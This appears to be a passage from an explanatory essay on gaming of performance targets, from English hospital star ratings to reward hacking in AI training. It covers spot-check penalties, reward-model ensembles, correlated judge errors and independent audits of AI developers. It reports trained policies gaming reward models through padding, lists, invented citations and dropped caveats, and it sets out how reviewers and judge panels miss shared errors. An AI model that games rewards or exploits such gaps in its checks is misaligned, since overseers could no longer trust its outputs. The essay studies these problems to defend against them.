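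Reward training can similarly shift a model's behavior without any change of motive. If gamed outputs receive more reward than honest ones, a policy that rarely produces them at first can end up producing them most of the time.

The government could not tell from the reported numbers alone whether a trust that reported meeting its targets was doing well in every respect, neglecting everything unmeasured, meeting the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or falsifying the figures. The star ratings also hid good work, since critical care for adults was no better in hospitals with more stars. Neither Shipman's murders nor the deaths at Bristol would have cost an institution a star.

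### Three remedies

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets. Before targets were introduced, over 20 percent of emergency patients waited more than four hours, and some people waited more than 18 months for an operation. The known alternatives to targets also had failures of their own. Bevan and Hood proposed three changes that they expected to reduce gaming but not end it.

The first change Bevan and Hood proposed was to make performance assessment less predictable, as Smith had earlier advised. Managers who know exactly what the government will measure, and when, can prepare for it, as happened during the monitoring week. Bevan and Hood compared their proposal to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras stand, but not which ones are working or what speed triggers them. To reconcile this with openness, a government can publish the procedure in advance and the details afterward, much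 as a lottery can publish its rules without revealing the winning numbers. Economists have since modeled when keeping an indicator's weight secret helps.

Old records show that statistical monitoring of deaths in Shipman's practice would have flagged him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it, while the same test would have cast suspicion on innocent doctors.

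The second remedy was to audit the data. British hospitals already faced numerous regulators, but hardly any of them regularly checked the figures behind the ratings. Bevan and Hood called this the "audit hole". They recommended an independent body modeled on the "Office of Performance Data" proposed by Robert Behn, an American scholar of public management. It would ask whether each reported improvement was genuine, and whether it had been achieved by letting something harder to measure get worse. The second question matters most in cases like the Bristol eye department. Bevan and Hood suspected that the hole existed because a government that wants to report success has little interest in finding out that the success is false. Soviet supervisors had been in the same position, since they were judged by the same indicators as the factories they supervised, and they often knowingly allowed gaming.

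Auditors can also compare an organization's reported figures with what normal work would produce. Pidd and Gunal (2009), in *Understanding target-driven action in A&E performance using simulation*, built a computer model of an emergency department's normal work and compared its results with the performance of two real departments under the four-hour target. The method requires an accurate model of normal work, but it does not require anyone to admit to gaming the target.

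The third remedy was face-to-face scrutiny, including random visits. Much of the evidence of gaming came from inspectors who visited trusts. Inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia almost always got a useful tip from staff during a visit. Staff at Bristol were distressed by what was happening in children's heart surgery, so a visit might have exposed the problem when statistics did not. Inspectors can misjudge what they see, but on a visit they can hear about things that nobody thought to measure.

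There is less evidence for the three remedies than for the problem. Bevan and Hood cite Soviet history, where newspaper criticism restrained managers somewhat, and they cite inspections that happened to uncover gaming. Nobody compared trusts that faced random visits with trusts that did not.

### Later evidence on the four-hour target

Later researchers disagreed about how much harm the targets did. Some of the most favorable evidence concerns the four-hour limit in emergency departments. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts with such departments and found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006. They found no evidence of any of the side effects critics had predicted, including reduced effort on unmeasured work and improvements that existed only on paper. But Gubb (2009), in *Have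 targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argued that the hardest problems in health care were cultural, such as poor teamwork and communication, and that targets had made them worse.

Deaths are a better test than either argument, but the target's effect on them was hard to measure. The target began across England at once, which left no comparison group, and there were no systematic data on waits from before it. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used data on 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013. They plotted how many patients left at each waiting time and found a very large spike just before four hours. They then fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the distribution away from the limit to estimate how many patients would have left at each time between 180 and 400 minutes without the incentive. The difference between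 the actual and estimated numbers showed how many patients the target had moved forward.

The patients moved forward to meet the four-hour limit were generally sicker than those who would have left early anyway, so a simple comparison of death rates on either side of the limit would mislead. Gruber and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the patients moved forward resembled those who still waited longer. The two groups matched on age and arrival by ambulance, but the patients moved forward had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small.

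Affected patients waited 21 minutes less, and those whom the target moved from over the limit to under it left 59 minutes sooner on average. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent of the expected rate. The journal version, which Gruber and colleagues published in 2023, has the same main estimates.

They also found distortion. Doctors were 12 percent more likely to admit patients to the wards, but the additional patients admitted received no significant extra treatment. The admissions were mostly a way to end the recorded wait before the limit, and they raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatients by about 5 percent. The King's Fund, a health policy charity, had earlier reported a similar pattern, with 66 percent of admissions from emergency departments coming in the last ten minutes before the limit, when only 21 percent of all emergency patients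 left. These findings qualify Kelman and Friedman's conclusion, although they come from later years.

Gruber and colleagues also checked whether shorter waits or extra admissions had reduced deaths. The sickest groups of patients had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in deaths, but no larger rise in admissions. On days when the wards were full, extra admissions were rarer, but deaths fell by about the same amount. Both patterns suggest that the shorter waits saved lives. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes an English study of more than 5 million patients that also linked long waits to deaths, with one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival.

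So a spike at a limit does not prove that an indicator has become useless. Falsification explains little of the emergency department spike. Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of the recorded times, which should be evenly spread if nobody has altered them, and concluded that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 percent. Most of the spike came from patients who actually left sooner, and waiting in an emergency department is itself bad for sick people. The ambulance spike was different, because changing a recorded time from nine minutes to eight does not get an ambulance to a patient sooner.

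The study measures only the short-run effect of the four-hour incentive, with staff numbers and computer systems held fixed, and provides little evidence about star ratings, which had ended years earlier. The incentive may also have caused other harms that the study did not measure. OHE, a health economics research body, published an analysis of 161 English trusts in which those with shorter average waits had more patients return to hospital within 28 days. These trusts may have discharged patients too early, though a correlation between trusts cannot establish this.

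LSE's account of Bevan's research concludes from this history that targets with sanctions can work where they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate. It cites hospital waits, ambulance response times and school league tables as examples, and policing as a case where the numbers are only proxies and pressure can make performance worse. The rule is sensible, but ambulance times are a poor example, because the regulator found signs of altered times in a third of ambulance trusts.

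### The arithmetic of spot checks

Random checks are the easiest remedy to apply to model training. A developer who cannot carefully review every output can review a random sample and subtract a penalty from the reward of any that gamed the score. Bevan and Hood did not work out how large the penalty must be, but the calculation is simple.

Suppose a gamed output earns 1 more unit of reward than an honest one, and a reviewer checks 5 percent of outputs and always recognizes gaming. With a penalty F, the average gain from gaming is 1 − 0.05F, which is negative only if F exceeds 20. At a penalty of 10, gaming still gains half a unit on average, so training continues to favor it. If gaming earns 4 more units instead of 1, the penalty must exceed 80 to make the average gain negative.

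Real reviewers miss some gamed outputs and wrongly penalize some honest ones. Let s be the share of checked gamed outputs that they catch, and f the share of checked honest outputs that they penalize. An honest output then loses 0.05 × f × F on average, and gaming has a lower expected reward than honesty only if F exceeds 20/(s − f).

| Gamed outputs caught (s) | Honest outputs wrongly penalized (f) | Penalty must exceed | Average loss to an honest output at that penalty |
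|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 0% | 25 | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 29 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 10% | 50 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 20% | 200 | 2 |

If the reviewer penalizes honest and gamed outputs equally often, no penalty is large enough to deter gaming. A reviewer that can only weakly tell them apart also causes harm. In the last row, an honest output loses an average of 2 units, twice what gaming gains, which strongly pushes the policy away from anything that looks like gaming to the reviewer, including good work.

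The averages also hide differences between kinds of gaming. Suppose half the gamed outputs contain invented citations and half contain padding, and the reviewer always notices padding but never checks a citation. The overall catch rate is 50 percent, which suggests a penalty of 40. That penalty removes only the padding, because invented citations still earn their extra unit however large the penalty is. Training then favors invented citations, and the catch rate among the remaining gamed outputs falls toward zero. The calculation therefore assumes that the check is accurate for every kind of gaming the policy can reach, and that it stays accurate while the policy changes. English auditors faced the same problem, since comparing ambulance logs with the reported times could reveal altered records but not that a depot had moved to town.

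Deterrence also works differently for people and models. A hospital manager who has never been caught gaming can stop after reading that a colleague lost her job for it. A policy in training changes only through the rewards its own outputs receive. If it produces ten gamed outputs and a reviewer checks 5 percent of outputs at random, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten is checked, in which case training reinforces them all.

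Frequent checks with small penalties teach faster than rare checks with large ones, even when the average penalty is the same. If 5 percent of outputs are checked and the penalty is 30, a gamed output gains 1 unit 95 percent of the time and loses 29 the rest of the time, for an average loss of half a unit. It takes about 170 gamed outputs before the random error in their average reward is as small as that loss. If half the outputs are checked and the penalty is 3, the average loss is the same, but 9 outputs are enough.

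The calculation fits models better than managers in one respect. Models are usually trained to maximize average reward, which a rare large penalty lowers in exact proportion to its size and frequency, whereas managers may overreact to a small risk of dismissal or ignore it. A training penalty can also be made as large as needed, while a manager can't be punished much beyond dismissal.

### Self-assessment, and the audit of AI developers

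The government published the last star ratings in July 2005. The Annual Health Check replaced them. It kept the targets, relied less on visits, and added self-assessment by trusts and routine analysis of existing data. Responsibility for auditing the quality of health service data also passed from the Audit Commission to a regulator with no staff in trusts. Bevan and Hood thought the audit hole was getting wider.

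The scandal at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, unfolded under this later system. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis reported in 2013 on years of appalling care there. It concluded that the trust had sacrificed acceptable care to pursue access targets, a balanced budget and foundation status. Foundation status brought more independence from government, and two separate regulators had assessed the trust's application for it, one on clinical quality and one on finance. *First, do no harm*, an article by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, points out that hospitals had to rate some of their own strengths and weaknesses, and that managers were less likely to report signs of failure if this put the application at risk. The inquiry made 290 recommendations and called for simpler regulation. We cannot tell from one hospital how often self-assessment fails,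 but every applicant had the incentive that Full Fact describes.

The four-hour limit remained in place after the star ratings ended. In 2010 the government lowered the share of patients that hospitals had to treat in time from 98 to 95 percent, and hospitals later paid fines for missing the target. By 2022 NHS England planned to abolish the limit. Black (2022) opposed the plan in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, arguing that much longer waits increase deaths among admitted patients.

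Companies that develop AI models are in a similar position to the trusts. They run many of the tests on their own models, choose the test conditions, and publish the results, which customers and governments use to judge them. The people making these choices know the value of a good score and follow the news, so remedies designed for managers apply much more directly to them than to a policy in training.

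In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed his own to accepting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator working inside a company is more like an inspector who visits than an analyst who studies the data that organisations submit, and could likewise benefit from tips from staff. The pledges are too recent to have a track record, but the English experience suggests several conditions that would matter.

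The ambulance spike was visible only in the times of individual calls, not in the summary percentage. Evaluators of a model would likewise need the full record of test runs, including those the company abandoned or repeated, and the prompts and settings it used. Evaluators would also need to choose some of the tests and their timing without notice, since a company that knows when the review will happen can prepare for it, as hospitals prepared for the monitoring week.

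Independence is harder to achieve. Bevan and Hood thought that England's semi-independent regulators gave the star ratings limited credibility because most of them were not independent enough. If an AI company can choose its evaluators, end their access or approve what they publish, even skilled evaluators have a reason to be lenient. A legal duty to undergo audits could remove some of the company's control, if someone else appointed the auditor.

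Finally, a finding must have consequences. Even spot checks that catch every case have no effect if the penalty is zero. A voluntary commitment leaves the penalty to customers, investors and the press, who can act only on what the evaluators are free to publish.

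## Several imperfect measures at once: from multiple operationalism to reward-model ensembles

Bevan and Hood wanted auditors to check the reported numbers. Campbell had also hoped that evaluators could check several imperfect measures against one another, since a trick that raises one may not raise the others. Psychologists, including Campbell, had worked out this reasoning in the 1950s to find out what their tests were measuring. Machine learning researchers now train policies on the combined scores of several reward models for much the same reason.

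### Agreement between unlike methods

Multiple operationalism means measuring one thing by several methods whose errors have different causes, and trusting what the methods agree on. It is incompatible with the Texarkana contractors' defense that learning is whatever the agreed test measures. A written test favors pupils who are good at taking tests, and a teacher's opinion favors pupils the teacher likes. If both methods rank the same pupils highest, neither test-taking skill nor charm easily explains the agreement, so learning is the most likely cause.

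The argument fails if the methods share a source of error. Two written tests may agree because both favor the same test-taking skill. Campbell and the psychologist Donald Fiske addressed this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), where they proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulating the correlation between every pair of results. In the invented example below, pupils take written tests in reading and arithmetic, and their teacher also rates them in both subjects. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

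| | Reading test | Arithmetic test | Reading rating | Arithmetic rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test | 0.90 | | | |
| Arithmetic test | 0.41 | 0.90 | | |
| Reading rating | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.85 | |
| Arithmetic rating | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The diagonal entries show how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated. The two entries of 0.53 correlate the same subject measured by different methods, so they show agreement about the trait. The entries of 0.16 show how weakly reading and arithmetic correlate when they are measured by different methods. The two subjects correlate much more strongly when the same method measures both, at 0.41 for the tests and 0.57 for the ratings, and most of that increase comes from the shared method.

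Campbell and Fiske required agreement about a trait to be stronger than agreement that comes from a shared method. The written tests pass, because the reading test correlates more strongly with the teacher's reading rating (0.53) than with the arithmetic test (0.41). The teacher's ratings fail, because the reading rating correlates more strongly with the arithmetic rating (0.57) than with the reading test (0.53). The teacher is partly rating a general impression of the pupil, which psychologists call a halo effect. Someone who had only the ratings would see two consistent measures and could not detect this effect.

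In 1979 Campbell and Thomas Cook named two mistakes. Mono-operation bias comes from relying on a single measure, and mono-method bias comes from using several measures that all work the same way. Adding more measures of the same kind corrects only mono-operation bias.

### Ridgway's objection

Campbell and Fiske wanted to know what a measure means, and nobody in their example gains from a high score. Ridgway worried about rewards and argued that a combined measure introduces its own distortions, a claim that simple arithmetic supports.

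Suppose a school's bonus depends on the average of three measures. An hour of better teaching raises each measure, and so the average, by 1 point. An hour spent on a trick that raises only one measure by 5 points raises the average by about 1.7. The trick still raises the bonus more than teaching does, so the school will look for whichever measure is easiest to inflate. If the bonus depends on the lowest of the three measures, the trick earns nothing unless it raises that measure, but real improvement in the other two also earns nothing. England's star ratings had a similar fault, since a few key targets mattered most.

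Ridgway was right that every rule for combining measures creates its own incentives, but his argument does not settle whether a combination leads to more gaming than a single measure would. Researchers can test this in machine learning by training the same policy once with a single measure and once with a combination, a comparison that is hard to make in an organization.

### Combining the scores of several reward models

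A reward-model ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same output. Researchers must choose a rule for combining the scores into one number. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three:

- the mean of the scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which is the variance of the scores multiplied by a constant

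In this invented example, five reward models score three answers, and the penalty is half the variance.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A poor answer that fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| A poor answer that fools every model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks the answer that fools one model above the sound answer, just as the school's trick ranked above better teaching, while the other two rules rank it below. No rule detects the answer that fools every model. This is a shared error, a mistake that several measures make on the same case.

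The scores must also be comparable. Training on pairs of answers fixes only the difference between their scores, so one model could add 10 to its score for every answer to a prompt without changing any of its predictions. A second model that added nothing would then nearly always supply the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small term to training that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

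### An ensemble under a synthetic judge

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by researchers at Cambridge and University College London, reports the more hopeful of the two main experiments. The team used the proxy–gold design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model that labeled the training data and later judged the results. They also ran a version with a random 25 percent of the labels flipped, because human raters disagree about that often.

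Each ensemble had five members trained on identical data. They differed only in their random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The seed determined the starting values of the small layer that produces the score and the order in which each member saw the training pairs.

For best-of-n selection, the team sampled as many as 12,500 answers per prompt. With flipped labels, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 75 percent higher than the average for single reward models. With clean labels, it was about 30 percent higher. The worst-case and penalty rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

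Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The worst-case and penalty rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01), which did not notably lower quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

The 75 percent increase sounds larger than it is. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so a percentage change depends partly on where zero is set. The team also counted how often the ensemble's chosen answer had a higher gold score than a single model's choice for the same prompt. With flipped labels and best-of-n selection, this happened about 58 percent of the time for all three rules, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

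The team also tracked disagreement among the five models during reinforcement learning. Under the mean rule, the variance among their scores almost tripled with clean labels and grew to about 2.5 times its initial value with flipped labels. Under the penalty rule with flipped labels, it rose by only about 20 percent. This fits Ridgway's objection, because the policy was finding answers that some models overrated, and averaging the scores did not filter those answers out.

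Although the mean is imperfect, an ensemble still has the advantage that a developer does not have to pick one safe model. Picking one in advance is difficult, because the single model that fitted its validation data worst did not overoptimize, while others that fitted better did.

The sample answers show problems that the gold score did not capture. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport but then repeated itself for a long paragraph. The policy trained with the disagreement penalty wrote a tidier answer but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The team described the ensemble answers as strong, and they are easier to read, but none of the five small reward models could detect an error in distance.

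### An ensemble under two judges

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google studied how much the members of an ensemble need to differ, using reward models trained on human preferences. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a huge amount of general text, which a shorter stage called fine-tuning then turns into a reward model. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. For each task, they fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

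The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point or less. But they often disagreed when the researchers used them to select answers. In one test, 3-billion-parameter reward models each chose the best of 16 summaries of a Reddit post. Two models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 57 percent of the time, and two from different runs did so 40 percent of the time.

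The scores for the winning summaries show the same pattern. When a model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.2 points above its average for an unselected summary. Models from the same pretraining run scored the winner about 2.0 points above average, and models from other runs scored it about 1.7 points above. Like the teacher's two ratings, models with the same pretraining agreed partly because of their common origin.

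Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs also worked better. The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat a summary from the unoptimized policy, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. Each ensemble averaged its members' scores.

| Size of each reward model | One model | Five models, same pretraining | Five models, different pretraining |
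|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Every ensemble beat a single model the size of one of its members. But an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, nearly 4 billion parameters in total, did no better than one 3-billion-parameter model. A single larger reward model could therefore provide most of the benefit, although the gains from ensembling and from using a larger model can be added together.

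In reinforcement learning, the ensembles lost quality more slowly than single models but did not always avoid the loss. Using the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, the researchers trained one summarizing policy on a single reward model and another on an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. The policies scored −1.78 and −0.82, respectively, with the larger judge. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the scores were −0.40 and −0.37. The weaker penalty allowed more optimization and made both policies' summaries worse, but the ensemble policy's score fell only about a third as far as the single-model policy's.

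The researchers suspected that a judge trained on the same preferences would share the reward models' errors. They therefore also asked PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data, which of two answers was better. Ensembles still beat single models in PaLM 2's judgments, but those judgments revealed more reward hacking. Policies trained by reinforcement learning won less often as they moved further from their starting point, in cases where the other judge's results had shown less of a problem.

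### The failures that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the optimized policies' outputs with the preference data and found habits that the ensembles had failed to stop:

- An assistant trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was roughly 50 percent for three of the five members used alone, and also for the ensemble.
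- Summaries trained on human preferences became twice as long, and the longest passage they copied from the source also doubled in length. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, but never this much.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says little contains few mistakes.

The errors went in opposite directions on the two summarizing tasks, so they came from what the training data rewarded, not from a general flaw in the reward models. All five ensemble members had learned from the same data and extrapolated in the same way when the policy moved far outside it. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases close to their training data, but far from it they can confidently agree on a wrong score, like the five scores of 4 in the example above.

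This explains why the two experiments reached different conclusions. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used the weaker kind of ensemble, whose members shared the same pretraining, so greater diversity can't account for its better result. The difference probably comes from the judge, a gold model whose labels were correct by definition. The flipped labels were random and favored neither lists nor length, so the remaining errors were mostly scattered and averaged out. If the gold model had inherited a human bias toward long answers, the experiment would have counted longer answers as better.

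The Google experiment is better evidence about how ensembles work in practice, because it used real human preferences, with their slight biases, and one of its judges was not trained on them. The comparison is imperfect, since the teams used different models and tasks, and neither had people rate the final outputs.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Judges whose errors are correlated add less information than independent ones, and a short formula gives the difference. Suppose each of J judges gives a score equal to the true quality plus an error. The errors all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ.

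The variance of the sum of the errors is the J separate variances plus J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

For independent judges ρ is zero, and this reduces to σ²/J. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.67 independent judges. As more judges are added, the effective number approaches one divided by the correlation, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 can never be worth more than two independent judges.

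| Average correlation of errors | 2 judges | 5 judges | 20 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 3.48 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) connects the formula to Leslie Kish, who in 1965 described the same loss in surveys, where interviewing neighbors yields less information than interviewing strangers. The formula may also help explain why *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found little difference between ensembles of four and five members.

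Afrin and Shihab add the effect of optimization. If the errors are normally distributed, best-of-n selection overstates the quality of the winner by at most σ × √(2 log n / E) on average, where E is the effective number of judges. For one judge and 64 candidates, the limit is 2.9σ. Using five judges with a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 2.2σ, but increasing the number of candidates to 1,024 raises it back to 2.9σ, so a larger search can cancel the reduction from adding judges.

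Two judges can make mostly unrelated errors on ordinary answers and still both fail on one rare kind of answer. Optimization selects for those answers, so an average correlation measured on ordinary answers can make a panel look safer than it is.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot detect a shared error from the judges' scores without further information or assumptions. Suppose three judges score an answer at 8, 8 and 7. The answer may be worth about 8, and the judges nearly right. Or it may be worth 4, and all three overrate it by 3 or 4 points because they score answers with lists too highly. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. In general, one can add any amount to the true quality of an answer and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any score.

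Disagreement also fails to reveal errors that all judges share, since judges who always agree may be wrong together. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all judges share and an individual part u. Averaging over J judges leaves an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement among them is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, which does not depend on c. A penalty for disagreement therefore acts only on the errors that averaging already reduces, and it may penalize cases where the average is accurate.

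Shared error can be detected only with an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the panel. Anchors have errors too. If an anchor's score for an answer is too low, every judge's score appears too high, which looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab solve this by computing each judge's error against two anchors and then calculating the covariance between the two sets of errors. The anchors' mistakes cancel if they are unrelated to each other and to the judges' mistakes. In a simulation where the true variance of the average error was 0.625, the estimate from two anchors was within 0.002 of that value, while the estimate from a single noisy anchor was too high.

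They advise choosing anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate model acting as a judge. Campbell and Fiske gave much the same advice in 1959, when they asked for methods as different as possible. In both cases the researcher has to assume that different methods have unrelated errors. Correlations cannot prove this, since two very different methods could still share a bias that nobody has thought of.

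Afrin and Shihab treat an anchor as a noisy reading of true quality. Campbell and Fiske had no measure they could treat as close to the truth, so they compared traits as well as methods. Ensemble researchers rarely compare traits, although it would be easy. A developer could treat length as a second trait and check whether the reward models' scores follow an independent quality rating more closely than they follow length. Eisenstein and colleagues did part of this check by hand when they counted lists and measured the length of summaries.

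Anchors are hard to find where they matter most. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Mathematics barely needs a reward model because its answers can be checked exactly, but open-ended writing has no such check. Afrin and Shihab also used their method to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error in a real mathematics task. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimated that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

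### Ensembles and mixed panels in later tests

Later experiments have mostly used ensembles as a baseline for a rival method, so the researchers had a reason to want the ensembles to do badly. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on ensembles of four reward models, using the worst-case and penalty rules. They report that the policy still overoptimized. Their own method, which discourages the policy from using words that the reward model's training data would not contain at that point in the text, reached higher gold scores.

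Their most useful result concerns why ensembles fail. When they compared the policy's answers with those of the initial model, the reward model picked the same winner as the gold model 76 percent of the time if the answers resembled its training text, but only 58 percent of the time if they did not. The share of unfamiliar answers also grew as training went on. If all four members do little better than chance on such answers, combining them adds little.

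Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared four-member ensembles with a single reward model merged from several specialized parts. The ensemble took about four times as long as the merged model to score a batch of answers. The gold model was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, the weakness the Google team had pointed out. But they also asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to compare the final policies' answers. The best merged model beat the mean ensemble 22 percent of the time, lost 18 percent and tied 60 percent. A version of the merged model with fewer active parts lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won.

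Both versions did better against the worst-case ensemble than against the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues had also found that the mean was usually the best or nearly the best combining rule. The evidence for the more cautious rules therefore comes mainly from the synthetic experiment with flipped labels. Ridgway correctly identified a weakness of the mean, but the cautious rules did not outperform the mean in these later experiments.

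Training several copies of one model is an easy way to build an ensemble, but the copies' errors are unlikely to be independent. Using models from different developers might work better, since they differ in architecture and training data. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models from five families on pairs of answers, one good and one using a particular trick. The models differed in how well they resisted some tricks. For one type of false appeal to authority, six models picked the good answer at least 83 percent of the time, while the other two picked it only 34 and 44 percent of the time. A mixed panel would probably handle this trick well.

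Every model was weak on other tricks. For one kind of broken legal reasoning, the rates ran from 46 to 79 percent, with an average of 62 percent. For answers that dropped necessary caveats, the average was 60 percent. The benefit of combining the models depends on whether they fail on the same pairs, which these rates do not show. A majority vote of seven judges who are each right 62 percent of the time would be right about 75 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but only 62 percent of the time if they all failed on the same pairs.

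The evidence so far suggests a lot of overlap. Afrin and Shihab cite several recent papers that found correlated errors across large model families. One of them, Guneet Kohli's *Nine judges, two effective votes* (2026), is named for its result. By the formula above, nine judges are worth two independent ones when their errors correlate at about 0.44 on average, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

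Afrin and Shihab measured a panel of reward models from three families and found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against a single held-out reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors the judges share.

In a separate test on mathematics problems, they tried every possible combination of five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the judges picked one. Panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, though the gain could be as small as 0.3 points given the uncertainty. None of the more complicated combining rules clearly beat the mean. With the mean, the five judges picked a correct answer for 10 percent of the test problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 40 percent of them.

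## Measures hidden from those being measured: unobtrusive measures, secret weights and private test sets

The reward models in the previous section all helped to set the reward, so training could find whatever fooled them. Another approach is to hide the measure from whoever is being measured, as Bevan and Hood proposed for English hospitals. Evaluators can do this in three ways, which work for different reasons. They can take a measurement that nobody notices, announce a test but keep its questions or their weights secret, or replace the questions so often that knowing the old ones is of little use.

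### Measurements that nobody notices

*Unobtrusive Measures* (Webb, Campbell and colleagues, 1966) collected ways of studying people without asking them anything. At Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, staff had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. The wear gave a rough ranking of the exhibits by popularity. One investigator estimated how much whisky people in an officially dry town drank by counting the empty bottles in their trash. When television reached one community, library loans of fiction fell but loans of nonfiction did not.

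The book grew out of a seminar at Northwestern University in which inventing odd measures became a game, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*. It addressed two weaknesses of interviews and questionnaires, which "create as well as measure attitudes" and reach only people who are available and willing to answer. Psychologists call a measure reactive when taking it changes the behavior it records. Kazdin (1979), in *Unobtrusive measures in behavioral assessment*, saw the same risk in clinical psychology, where investigators observed clients' behavior directly, usually with the clients' knowledge.

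Webb and colleagues wanted to use these measures alongside interviews, since every method has its own faults. Floor tiles near an entrance, for example, wear out regardless of which exhibit stands there. They also did not want to weight all evidence equally, and quoted a legal scholar's remark that anyone would believe dog tracks in the mud over a hundred witnesses who swore that no dog had passed. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* warns that researchers have less control over data collected unobtrusively and that some concepts may have no unobtrusive measure.

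The protection lasts only until people notice that someone is acting on the measure. If the police in the dry town had fined households by the number of bottles, residents would soon have put their bottles somewhere else. Unobtrusive measures therefore suit Campbell's rule of judging policies, not people. A researcher can count bottles before and after a new law without the count helping or harming any household.

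Hidden measurement also raises the question of consent. Museum evaluators still follow visitors discreetly to record where they stop and for how long, and Kera Collective's *A Quiet Unease About Timing and Tracking Observations in Museums* expresses one experienced evaluator's discomfort with the practice.

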